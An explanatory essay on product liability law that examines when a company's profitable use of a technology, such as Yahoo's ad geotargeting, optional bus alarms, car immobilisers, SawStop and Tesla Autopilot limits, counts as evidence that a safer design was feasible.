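# When a firm's profitable use of a technology counts as legal proof that a safer design was feasible

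## What must a court find before it calls a safer design feasible?

Product liability law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries that their defective products cause. When an injured person sues over a missing safeguard, the maker often answers that nobody could have built it, or not at a price anyone would pay. Sometimes the claimant can reply that the maker already uses the same technology to make money. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company because its product did not react when their son wrote about suicide. The company's engineers testify that software cannot reliably pick such messages out of millions of conversations. Under cross-examination, they agree that the company scans the same conversations for song lyrics because music publishers would otherwise sue it.

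The lyrics scanner is a commercial capability, meaning something a firm can technically do and already does to earn money or protect its business. Scanning for signs of suicide would be a protective use of the same technology. A jury will want to know why the company built the lyrics scanner but not the protective one. How much the lyrics scanner proves depends on what the court has to find, and most people would underestimate what that includes.

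Both scanners would be classifiers, programs that score how likely an input is to belong to a category. The firm picks a threshold, the score above which the result triggers an action such as blocking a reply or alerting a human reviewer. A harmless message that scores above the threshold is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless messages, and when real cases are rare, the false positives can far outnumber them. If a classifier scans a million messages, 100 of them from people in danger, and catches 90 of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 10,000 false positives. Any claim that a firm can detect such messages therefore depends on the threshold and on how many mistakes the firm will accept.

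### Two tests for a bad design

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's plan, as when a bottle explodes because of a hairline crack. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every unit has it. Poor instructions or warnings are a separate category. A missing safeguard in software is normally a design defect because every user gets the same software.

A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the bad unit with a good one. A design defect is present in every unit, so courts have used two other tests, both set out by the Supreme Court of California in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers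 outweigh its benefits. Jurors applying the second test may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer alternative was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what harm it would have done to the product and the consumer.

A claimant who wins under the consumer-expectations test does not have to argue about alternative designs. But consumers seldom know how safe a complicated product could be. The test can also work against injured people when a danger is open and obvious, because consumers already expect it, even if the maker could easily have removed it. Zarella (2016) made this point in a separate opinion in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a case in Connecticut's highest court. Many courts have dropped the test for design cases, and others keep it for simple failures. In the remaining cases, courts apply the risk-utility test, and the parties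 argue about alternative designs.

### The reasonable alternative design

The best-known version of that argument comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose product liability volume appeared in 1998. A Restatement is a private summary of the law of the American states and binds no one until a court adopts it. Under § 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, the professors who drafted the section, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they wanted to state the Hand formula in plain words. That formula is the negligence rule that weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm.

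As Zarella summarises the official comments, the claimant need not build a prototype and must show only that the maker could reasonably have designed something safer. This often requires expert testimony, but not when safer competing products are on the market or the safer design would be obvious to a layperson. The alternative need not be on sale, and FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* notes that an expert may instead testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted it at the time of sale.

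A commercial capability doesn't fit neatly into either route. The lyrics scanner is a different tool built on related technology, rather than a safer chatbot that a competitor sells. The family in the example therefore probably still needs an expert to explain to the jury why the technology would carry over to a chatbot, though this is easier when the expert can point to a running system instead of only a design on paper.

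A claimant does not have to prove a safer alternative design if the product violates a safety statute or regulation, or if the failure itself is evidence of a defect, as when a new television catches fire in normal use. The comments also allow for possible liability without an alternative design where a product is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose it.

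Writers disagree about how many states follow § 2(b). Twerski and Henderson found that in the "overwhelming majority" of American jurisdictions a design claim reaches a jury only with plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the test "has not been widely adopted", although most courts use some form of risk-utility. Twerski and Henderson were assessing their own work, so their finding calls for some caution. But Sharkey may be describing the rule that courts announce, while Twerski and Henderson describe the cases that courts let reach a jury. Connecticut's high court, for example, refused in 1997 to require an alternative design. Twelve years later, as Zarella reports, Twerski and Henderson could find no reported case of an ordinary design claim there that had gone to a jury without one. A claimant would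 therefore be unwise to sue without evidence of an alternative design, even in a state that doesn't formally require it.

### Texas and California

Texas wrote the requirement into a statute. Under § 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (1993), the claimant must prove, as more likely than not, that there was a "safer alternative design" and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The definition of a safer alternative has two parts:

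- In reasonable probability, it would have prevented the claimant's injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's utility.
- It was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the control of the maker or seller, through "existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge".

The family cannot avoid this by suing for negligence instead, because the Texas chapter covers claims over defective products under any legal theory. The definition also sets a date for judging feasibility, so a lyrics scanner that the chatbot company switched on in 2026 is weak evidence about a version it released in 2024. However, the words "reasonably achievable" let the family argue that the knowledge already existed in 2024.

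California instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers, mechanical arms that extend to the ground to steady the machine. Tobriner held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. His reason was that the feasibility and cost of alternatives involve "technical matters peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That reasoning applies at least as well to software, because the chatbot company knows what its classifiers can do and the family can find out only by suing.

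When the evidence is evenly balanced, this difference means that the claimant loses in Texas and the maker loses in California. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive moves partly toward California's approach by letting courts presume a defect in certain cases. The difference also changes how claimants use evidence of a commercial capability. In Texas they need it to help build their case, while in California they can use it to rebut the maker's testimony that nothing better was available.

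### Five findings, and how far commercial use supports each

Taken together, these rules break the question of a safer design into five findings. In California they are points for the jury to weigh, and once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the balance favours the design it chose. Where the burden stays with the claimant, as it does in Texas and under § 2(b), the claimant must establish that the safer design was:

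1. **Possible.** Engineers could have built it with the knowledge of the time. This is "technologically feasible" in Texas and "mechanical feasibility" in California.
2. **Affordable.** The maker could have borne the cost, which Texas covers with the word "economically".
3. **Effective against this harm.** It would have prevented or reduced the injury that the claimant actually suffered.
4. **Compatible with a useful product.** It would not have spoiled what people buy the product for, or created new dangers of its own.
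5. **Unreasonable to omit.** Leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

From here on, a feasible design means one that was technically possible and affordable when the maker sold the product, and that would not have ruined the product's usefulness. A claimant can still lose even if the proposed design was feasible. In *Honda of America Manufacturing, Inc. v. Norman*, a Texas appeal court described the elements in § 82.005 as necessary but "not alone sufficient" for liability. The New Jersey Courts likewise observe, in the notes to their model jury instructions, that a maker's design is not automatically defective because the claimant's proposal is better on balance.

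Commercial use bears most directly on whether a safer design is possible. An engineer's testimony that nobody can build a device carries little weight once the device is in use. *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (Ausness, 2012) describes an Iowa case, *Hillrichs v. Avco Corp.*, in which the rollers of a cornpicking machine caught the plaintiff's hand. The machine had no emergency stop, and the maker answered that no cornpicker on the market had one. The plaintiff pointed out that printing presses and other machines with rollers already did, and the court upheld a judgment in his favour. But even to prove possibility, the existing use has to match the proposed one closely. A press and a cornpicker both have rollers that someone needs to stop. Lyrics are fixed strings of words that a program can compare with a catalogue, whereas people write about suicide in slang, in jokes and in fiction.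 If the two tasks differ that much, the company's lyrics scanner doesn't prove that it can detect writing about suicide.

A firm's profitable use of a technology is only partial evidence that a safer design was affordable. The plaintiff in *Hillrichs* also showed that a stop device would have cost less than fifty dollars, so the jury did not have to infer a price from the printing presses. A firm that runs a classifier for business has already paid for engineers and computers, which makes its claim that it cannot afford a safer design less convincing. But the protective use may need new training data and people to review every alarm, without the revenue that covers the costs of the commercial use. Ausness adds that commercial feasibility depends on more than price, since inventions also fail for lack of demand or supporting infrastructure.

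Effectiveness is largely a separate matter. The claim that reached a second trial in *Hillrichs* concerned only the extra injury the plaintiff suffered because he could not stop the machine quickly enough. Evidence about printing presses could not establish how much of that injury a stop would have prevented. The chatbot family has a longer causal chain to establish, because the classifier would have had to flag their son's messages, the flag would have had to trigger a response, and the response would have had to help.

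Commercial use also hardly bears on whether the product would have remained useful with the safeguard. In *Barker*, a competitor offered outriggers as an option on a taller loader, so they were clearly possible. The maker's experts argued instead that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, and that seat belts, another missing feature, would have kept the operator from getting out quickly in an emergency. Tobriner also discussed an earlier case in which moving a car's fuel tank might have averted one explosion but made other, more common accidents worse. For a classifier, the comparable drawbacks are mostly false positives. A user whose lyric is wrongly flagged loses a verse, but wrongly flagging a conversation about grief might lead to a call to the police.

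The remaining question is whether the omission was unreasonable, and on that question the argument has more emotional than legal force. "They had the tool and used it only for money" is a powerful thing to tell a jury, but under *Barker* the jury in a strict liability case judges the condition of the product, not the reasonableness of the maker's conduct. Zarella calls that distinction artificial, and jurors may well ignore it. Even so, a firm's profit from one use of a technology does not show how the risks of another use compare with its benefits.

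### What a ruling proves depends on its stage

Courts make these findings late in a lawsuit, if at all. A case opens with a complaint, which contains one side's allegations. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a legal claim, so a refusal to dismiss lets the claim proceed but establishes nothing about the technology. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the court treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. The court did not decide whether the app was defective.

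A verdict rests on trial evidence, but it binds only the parties, and judges can reduce the award or overturn the verdict. In the Honda case, the jury awarded $60 million to the parents of a woman who had died, and the trial judge reduced this to $38 million before the appeal.

An appellate holding is a higher court's ruling on a point of law. Lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow it, but it may leave the facts open. The jury in Barker sided with the maker by ten votes to two, and the Supreme Court of California reversed because the trial judge had misstated the test for a defect. The decision is therefore strong authority on who must prove what, but not on whether a loader needs outriggers. Zarella's opinion is a concurrence, written by a judge who agreed with the result for his own reasons, and it carries less weight than a holding or a verdict. The majority in that case kept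 Connecticut's older tests.

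## How does a profitable use become evidence that protection was possible?

In 2000 a Paris judge rejected Yahoo's claim that it could not build a safeguard, citing the company's advertising technology as evidence. Yahoo's American website, yahoo.com, ran auctions where anyone could list goods. Some sellers listed Nazi flags and insignia, which French criminal law forbids displaying. That April LICRA, a French league against racism, sued Yahoo to stop people in France from seeing the auctions, and UEJF, the French union of Jewish students, joined the suit.

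The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ruled for them on 22 May. He told Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the Nazi auctions, or any other Yahoo page that defended Nazism or denied its crimes. Yahoo's main argument was that no technical means of doing this existed. Even if it did, Yahoo added, it would cost too much, might endanger the company and would compromise the internet as a "space of liberty". Gomez sets out these arguments and his answers to them in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November.

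### What the experts told the judge

Gomez asked three experts whether Yahoo was right. The Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the web* names them as Ben Laurie from Britain, François Wallon from France and Vinton Cerf, an American whom the French press called a founding father of the internet.

Their report starts with the IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. Access providers assign these numbers from their own blocks, so a website can often work out a visitor's provider and therefore the country the visitor is probably in. The French association of access providers told the experts that 20.57% of connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. A survey had found that the association's members served 87% of home internet users. Multiplying 87% by the remaining 79.43% gives about 69%, and the experts estimated that Yahoo could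 identify roughly 70% of French users by address.

The other 30% were harder to locate. Customers of AOL in France appeared to be in Virginia, where AOL's network supplier had its headquarters. Large companies' private networks hid their employees' real addresses, and "anonymizer" sites hid the address of anyone who used them. Laurie and Wallon therefore proposed that Yahoo ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, perhaps only when they searched for the word "Nazi". Sellers usually put that word in their listings because it attracted buyers. The two experts thought Yahoo could filter out close to 90% of French users by using both addresses and declarations.

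Cerf disagreed about the declaration. Users could lie, he wrote, and many would resent the question or delete the cookie that stored their answer. He concluded that relying on users' locations for this kind of filtering did not appear "very feasible". Yahoo also submitted a note in which Cerf denied that anyone could locate an address with a high degree of reliability. At the hearing, however, he accepted that Yahoo could identify users' locations in the proportions given in the report. Gomez decided that the note didn't contradict the report, because a "high degree" of reliability must mean something well above 70%. All three experts thus supported the 70% figure, while the 90% figure depended on two of them and on users declaring their location honestly. According to *A Return to Lilliput* (Greenberg, 2002), Laurie posted an online apology for his part in the report the day after the order.

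### The judge's dilemma

Yahoo already sorted its visitors by country and showed advertising banners in French to people who opened its auctions site from France. Laurie and Wallon inferred that Yahoo "therefore has the technical means to identify them". Yahoo called the method "crude technology" of limited reliability.

Gomez answered that if the targeting did not work, Yahoo was either spending money with no hope of a return or deliberately misleading its advertisers about the service they were buying. He saw no sign of either, so he concluded that the targeting worked. The argument is effective because a company that disparages its own tool in court has to reconcile that with what it tells the customers who pay for it.

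He also used a second existing practice against Yahoo. It already refused to let people auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes, live animals or anything connected with paedophilia, and he thought that adding Nazi symbols to the list would cost very little. This ban is evidence of a different capability from the banners, because removing a category of goods for everyone required Yahoo to recognise the goods but not to know where its users were.

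Gomez also required Yahoo to check delivery addresses, reasoning that it would know where a purchase was going even if it could not locate the buyer's computer. He may have assumed a capability that Yahoo did not have. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2001), Yahoo only put the seller in touch with the highest bidder, and the two arranged payment and shipping privately. This is the weakest part of the order because no commercial use of delivery addresses supported it.

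On cost, Yahoo said some of the changes would require substantially more hardware. Gomez rejected this because the company had offered no convincing study to support it. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe a penalty of 100,000 francs (about $13,300) a day.

Before the ruling, Yahoo's lawyers had called the filter technically impossible. Afterwards, one of them regretted having to apply "measures that won't be effective" (Tagliabue, 2000, *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*). That is a better argument, and the banners are much weaker evidence against it.

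### Knowledge, jurisdiction and feasibility

Gomez used the banners for three purposes, and they are much better evidence for some than for others.

He used them first to show that Yahoo knew it was addressing people in France. Even very inaccurate targeting would be enough for this, because a company that shows French-language advertisements to visitors it believes to be French knows it has French visitors, even if it is often wrong about which ones they are.

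Gomez drew on that knowledge in ruling on jurisdiction, a court's authority to hear a case. Yahoo had argued that its auctions were aimed at Americans and ran on American servers. He had already held in May that he could hear the case because the harm occurred in France. Greenberg reads the November order as adding a further ground, that Yahoo was targeting French users. Accuracy hardly matters here either, since the banners only had to show a link between Yahoo's business and France.

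Proving that filtering was feasible takes more than proving that Yahoo knew it had French users. To filter visitors, Yahoo had to decide whether each one was French, and be right often enough for the filter to be worth having. It could have learned from a market survey that it had French users without being able to identify any of them.

Claimants can easily confuse knowledge with feasibility, because the same document is often relevant to both. Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example has an internal study estimating that one user in a thousand writes about suicide in a given week. The study is good evidence that the company knew of the danger. It may also show that the company could have found the family's son, depending on how the researchers made the estimate. If they ran a classifier over live conversations, the company had at least the beginnings of a detector, whereas a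 questionnaire would only have shown roughly how common such messages were.

### From the banner to the filter

Gomez did not set out his reasoning on feasibility as a chain, but it has four links:

1. Yahoo has a tool that picks out visitors in France.
2. Advertisers pay for the results, so the tool works.
3. Keeping French visitors away from Nazi auctions requires the same detection.
4. Only the action that follows is different. Yahoo withholds a listing instead of adding a banner.

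A firm can sometimes deny that it has the tool. It may merely buy the results from a supplier, or it may have acquired the tool after it sold the product in question, which would matter under a statute like the Texas one. Yahoo could make neither argument, since its banners were running on the auctions site during the lawsuit. But nobody had measured how often the banners reached the right people, and the experts' 70% came from data about French access providers. Judge Fisher, dissenting in part in the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme Et L'antisemitisme* (2006), objected that such data did not prove that Yahoo itself could locate its users. The data alone did not prove it, so Gomez needed both the banners, to connect the capability to Yahoo, and the experts' figure, to estimate how often it would work.

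Advertisers' payments are evidence that a tool works, but only to the standard advertisers care about. The judge's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the targeting was crude but still worth the money. An advertiser whose French banner reaches most French visitors, along with a few Belgians and Canadians, has probably got good value, because it only needs the tool to do better than showing banners at random. So Yahoo could have called its technology crude without admitting to either waste or deceit. It would then have had to say how crude, and its contracts and sales material might have undermined its answer, though Gomez cited neither.

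The claim that both uses need the same detection was unusually strong in this case. For the banner and for the filter alike, Yahoo had to answer the question "Is this visitor in France?" Greenberg notes that several companies were already selling location software for both purposes, to target advertisements and to help websites comply with local law. (One of them, Infosplit, was advising UEJF, and the court's experts found that its product could not locate AOL's French customers.)

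Unlike the banners, however, the filter had to recognise Nazi objects. This was fairly easy at the auctions because sellers labelled their goods, though the experts conceded that Yahoo could not exclude items that nobody had described as Nazi. It was much harder elsewhere on Yahoo. The May order also covered any page that "may be construed as an apology for Nazism", but the experts addressed only the auctions because the complaints about other services were too imprecise for them to propose a technical solution.

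People also behave differently when a tool works against them. Users have little reason to use an anonymizer to avoid a banner in French, but a collector of Nazi daggers has a reason to use one or to lie about being French. The experts' figures describe French users in general, so the success rate among determined buyers would presumably have been lower, and advertising results would not have shown this.

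The last link, that only the action differs, is the most likely to fail, because errors that are acceptable in advertising may not be acceptable in blocking. When Yahoo failed to recognise a French visitor, the advertiser lost one chance of a sale and probably never found out. The same failure in the filter would have let that visitor see a forbidden object. The opposite mistake was also more serious in a filter. A Belgian who saw a French banner could ignore it, but a filter would have refused a lawful page to a foreigner who dialled in through a French provider. The proposed declaration would have troubled many more people, because AOL's customers in France appeared to be in Virginia, and Yahoo could not question them without also questioning AOL's customers in America. Successful advertising is little evidence of how common such errors would be or how much harm each one would do.

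None of this makes Gomez's conclusion wrong. He had separate expert evidence about accuracy, and he was willing to accept a filter that missed a tenth or more of its targets. The banners refuted the claim that Yahoo had no means of telling French visitors from others. Yahoo then had to explain why a method good enough for its advertisers was not good enough for the filter, and it did not explain this well.

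### An injunction, and what American courts made of it

*LICRA and UEJF v. Yahoo!* was not a product liability case. The associations wanted an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the only damages were nominal. They did not have to show that Yahoo's auctions were defectively designed, or that leaving out a filter was unreasonable, because displaying the objects was already illegal in France. Gomez also considered what Yahoo could do within three months, not what it could have done at the date of a sale.

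The required success rate also differs. A court has good reason to order a filter that stops 70% of French visitors if the aim is to reduce how many reach Nazi auctions. But an injured claimant has to show that the tool would have worked in their own case, which may be one of those it tends to miss.

Yahoo dropped its French appeal and sued the two associations in California, asking the federal court there to declare the orders unenforceable in the United States. Judge Jeremy Fogel did so on 7 November 2001, holding that enforcement would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He refused the associations' request to gather evidence about Yahoo's technical abilities, calling the question "immaterial" because compliance would restrict protected speech whether or not Yahoo had the technology. He did not find that Gomez had been wrong about the filter.

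The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Yahoo's suit in January 2006 without deciding the free speech question. Eight of the eleven judges thought the California court had authority over the French associations. But three of those eight considered the dispute premature, and they joined the three who saw no such authority in voting to dismiss, making a majority of six. No French court had imposed a penalty on Yahoo by the time of the ruling. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, records that the Supreme Court declined to take the case that May.

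The case had become less urgent partly because Yahoo banned most items associated with hate groups from its auctions worldwide in early 2001. Yahoo said the French orders had nothing to do with the ban. A search of the auctions that October still found 69 listings for the word "nazi", mostly stamps and coins, which the new policy allowed. Yahoo had extended its list of forbidden goods, as Gomez had suggested, and did not need the technology behind the banners to do so.

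The appeal judges disagreed about how far to trust the Paris evidence. Judge William Fletcher, writing on this point for the three who found the case premature, read the experts as concluding that Yahoo was "readily able to distinguish" most users in France from those elsewhere. Fisher, writing for the five who would have let the case continue, called their report "replete with hearsay, technological assumptions and disclaimers". He noted that no American court had heard the experts cross-examined, and he wanted to send the feasibility question back to Fogel for a proper hearing. That hearing never took place because the suit was dismissed.

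## Does a safety feature sold on other models prove that the cheaper model was defective?

Yahoo's banners ran on the same auctions site that needed the filter, so the company could not say that the technology belonged to some other product. Claimants in product liability cases seldom have an example this close. The maker may sell the missing feature only as an extra or on a more expensive model, or the feature may belong to a rival or an inventor. The further the working example is from the product that caused the injury, the more the claimant has to prove by other means. That distance depends on who makes the feature, how similar the two products are, how long the feature existed before the sale and whether it does the same job.

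But even the closest possible example, a feature the maker offered for the very product in dispute, may not be enough.

### An extra that the buyer turned down

In 1988 Thomas Built Buses sold ten school buses to Huntington Coach, a New York bus company. Thomas offered an alarm that sounded whenever the driver shifted into reverse, but Huntington chose not to buy it. That September one of the buses was reversing in Huntington's yard when it severely injured Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the company. She argued that the bus was defective without the alarm because a reversing driver always has a large blind spot.

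Thomas already sold the alarm, so it could hardly dispute that it could make one. The case depended on why Huntington had refused it. Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, testified that the alarm "screams" and that the yard was in a residential neighbourhood where people already complained about noise. He told drivers to sound the ordinary horn instead. Scarangella offered no specific evidence in reply. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the trial judge's decision to keep the claim from the jury.

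The court set three conditions under which a maker is not strictly liable for leaving out optional safety equipment. DiFiore, in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*, quoted them in 2019 as the state's chief judge:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the feature is available.
- In some normal circumstances of use, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
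- The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without it, given how the buyer means to use the product.

Huntington met all three. New York Appellate Digest (2017) notes that the court called it a "highly knowledgeable consumer" and thought the risk small because the buses reversed only in the yard. The reasoning is that a buyer like Clifford knows his yard, drivers and neighbours, and the maker does not. The obvious objection is that Clifford made the choice and Scarangella was hurt by it. DiFiore conceded that the employer had not managed the risk successfully, since there was no evidence that the driver had sounded the horn, but the maker was still protected.

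In DiFiore's case, Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader for two days and was crushed when a small tree entered the open cab. Bobcat sold a kit with a half-inch plexiglass door for $800 to $1,000, and the loader cost the rental shop about $22,000. The kit came standard with attachments likely to throw debris, such as a brush saw, but not with the bucket Fasolas was using. A jury awarded $1 million. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against Bobcat because the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on the three conditions and had told it to ask whether the loader was safe for the "rental market". DiFiore reasoned that a rental shop may know its customers and control who rents what.

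The conditions still exclude many buyers. In a 2021 appeal published by the New York Courts, a truck's owner testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available, which was enough to put the first condition in dispute. A chatbot company that sold a self-harm filter only to schools would have similar trouble if a family using the ordinary app sued. The parents would probably not know the filter existed, let alone be experts in what the app does without it.

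In *Scarangella*, the price list established that the alarm was possible and, for practical purposes, affordable. Nobody tested whether it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. The alarm's noise counted against its usefulness, and she lost on the question of whether leaving it out was unreasonable.

### Standard on other trims and in other countries

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it recognises a coded chip in the key. For about a decade Hyundai and Kia sold many of their cheaper American models without one, while versions with push-button ignition had one. Canada has required immobilisers on new cars since 2007, so the Canadian versions had them too. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 American models and on 96% of other makers' models.

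From 2021 thieves shared videos showing how to strip the steering column and start the car with a USB plug. By February 2023 the American road safety regulator knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts.

These sales are about the best evidence there could be that a safer design was possible, because the same companies were putting the device into nearly the same cars in the same years. The Canadian cars are also good evidence that it was affordable, since they sold at mass-market prices. The more expensive American trims are weaker evidence on cost, because their buyers paid for a package whose price doesn't show how much the immobiliser alone would have added. An immobiliser also doesn't make the car worse, or disturb the neighbours as a loud alarm might.

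Harm and blame are harder to establish than feasibility. Immobilisers prevent this method of theft, but a pedestrian hit by a stolen Kia must also persuade a court that the manufacturer should be liable for what the thief did. American federal rules, unlike Canadian ones, did not require the device. A company that fits a feature only where the law requires it has shown that the feature is feasible, but whether it was unreasonable to leave it out elsewhere depends on the risk of theft there and what the company knew about that risk.

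No jury has answered these questions in the main litigation, which brought owners, insurers and cities before Judge James Selna in a federal court in California. In 2023 the companies agreed to settle with owners for about $200 million, in a deal covering about nine million cars. That November, Selna refused to dismiss much of the cities' case. In December 2025 the companies settled with 35 state attorneys general, promising immobilisers on all future cars sold in America and free reinforcement of the ignition on millions of existing ones. A settlement can reflect the cost of a trial or the fear of bad publicity as well as the strength of the evidence, so the immobilisers on other models have not legally established any of the five findings.

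Courts have refused to treat a better-equipped model as enough to prove that a cheaper one is defective. Such a rule would require every maker to build all its models to the standard of its best. *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (Torruella, 2011) describes two examples. One appeal court rejected a claim that a Volkswagen microbus was defective because it protected people in a crash less well than an ordinary car. Another rejected a claim over a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body than other models. The second court reasoned that requiring the safest possible version would end the sale of convertibles and sports cars.

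In both cases, though, the buyer got something in exchange for the lost protection. The microbus carried more people and cargo for little money, and the vest let its wearer move and keep cool. Someone who bought a Kia without an immobiliser got at most a slightly lower price. Looking at what the buyer got in return is probably the best way to tell a legitimate cheap model from a defective one, although a lower price is also a benefit and jurors will disagree about how much protection it is worth.

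### A device that only a rival or an inventor has

Price was central to *Osorio*. In 2005 Carlos Osorio was cutting wood on a building site in Massachusetts when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi table saw that his employer had bought for $179. His case relied on SawStop, a mechanism that senses when the blade touches flesh, then immediately stops the blade and pulls it down into the saw. Stephen Gass had invented it in 1999 and shown it to Ryobi in 2000, but no major toolmaker had adopted it.

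Osorio could not point to any Ryobi saw with the device, so he needed witnesses to show that Gass's invention could work on a cheap portable saw. Gass testified that SawStop would add "less than $150" to the price, which is little compared with the harm of losing a hand but a large increase for a $179 saw. The parties also disputed whether such a light saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. Under cross-examination, Gass agreed that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the brake when nobody had touched the blade, which matters on building sites. The jury also heard that Ryobi was developing flesh detection with its competitors, which made it harder to portray the idea as impractical.

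The jury awarded $1.5 million, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict. Ryobi had argued that Osorio needed to present an alternative that accounted for the saw's weight, cost and other features. Judge Torruella answered that Massachusetts law leaves it to the jury to balance those factors, and that extra cost or weight does not automatically defeat a claim. He also rejected Ryobi's argument that Osorio was really attacking all cheap portable saws. Courts generally refuse to condemn a whole category of products when no safer design exists, but Osorio had offered a safer design, and both sides had spent hours arguing about it.

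Osorio's evidence satisfied the jury on liability, but the appeal did not decide whether every small saw can or should carry SawStop. Torruella asked only whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict. Another jury could have heard the same testimony about price and false triggers and found for Ryobi. The extra weight would have been a bigger problem for Osorio in Texas, where the claimant must prove that the product would stay useful with the safer design.

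Ryobi had about five years to consider SawStop before it sold the saw, while the seller in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (McGee, 1980) had about two months to consider a kill switch, which stops a boat's motor if the driver falls out. In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a submerged stump and he was thrown into the water. The boat circled back with its motor running, and the propeller killed him. His family said that the boat should have had a kill switch. George Horton had begun developing one in November 1972, using a cord that ties the driver to the ignition key. He applied for a patent in January 1973, and Boatland assembled and sold Bailey's boat that March.

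Horton's switch needed no technical breakthrough, and racing boats had carried homemade versions for 30 years. By the time of the trial, Boatland itself was fitting kill switches. But Horton had kept his invention to himself until he got the patent in 1974, and other witnesses said that nobody could have bought such a switch in 1973. The jury found no defect. The Texas Supreme Court had to decide whether the jury should have heard the evidence that the switches were unavailable.

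A majority said yes. Justice McGee wrote that a claimant's strongest evidence of feasibility is "actual use by the defendant or others at the time of manufacture". The defendant may respond that nobody was using the device yet, or that a known device still needed time before anyone could put it into a product. He distinguished this from evidence of custom. The fact that other sellers also left out a safeguard is weak evidence of whether they could have included it.

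Justice Campbell, dissenting, thought the evidence the jury had heard was evidence of custom. The boat's manufacturer, Willis Hudson, had admitted that he could have made a switch from simple parts but, by Campbell's account, "didn't think about it". Boatland was only the retailer, and Campbell argued that whether a manufacturer could build a switch should not depend on whether a retailer could buy one.

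Campbell had the stronger argument on whether a kill switch was possible. If a maker can build the device itself, it matters little when someone else starts selling one. Texas's later statute, which counts "reasonably achievable" knowledge, seems closer to Campbell's view. But the majority was right that availability affects cost and delay. Jurors who had heard only that Boatland now fitted the switches might have assumed that it could easily have done so in 1973. The evidence showed that a kill switch was possible, but it did not persuade the jury that this boat was defective without one.

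The two courts also ranked the evidence differently. Justice McGee ranked existing use as the strongest evidence of feasibility, whereas Torruella held that Massachusetts law does not treat a product already on the market as the easiest way to prove it. A claimant with only an inventor's prototype would therefore prefer to sue under Massachusetts law.

### Limits that the maker could have set

In *Benavides v. Tesla* the claimants could get much of their evidence from Tesla rather than another company, because the car already did part of what they said it should have done. On 25 April 2019 George McGee (not the Texas judge of the same surname) was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles an hour, then dropped his phone and bent down to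 find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

Their lawyers said that Autopilot lacked three safeguards, and the evidence was not equally strong for all of them.

The first was geofencing, a limit on where drivers could use it. Tesla's manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on this road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the cruise control held the car to 45 miles an hour off highways unless the driver overrode it. The car therefore had rough data on what kind of road it was on, and geofencing would have needed much the same data. Federal crash investigators had recommended such limits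 to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal crash in 2016, but Tesla did not respond.

The claimants also wanted Tesla to monitor the driver's attention better. Tesla checked for hands on the wheel, and a driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout" that switched Autopilot off. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume Autopilot. Tesla was thus already detecting inattention and penalizing it. Making the penalty last longer looks like a small change, certainly compared with putting SawStop into a $179 saw. The camera that the claimants proposed would have been a bigger one.

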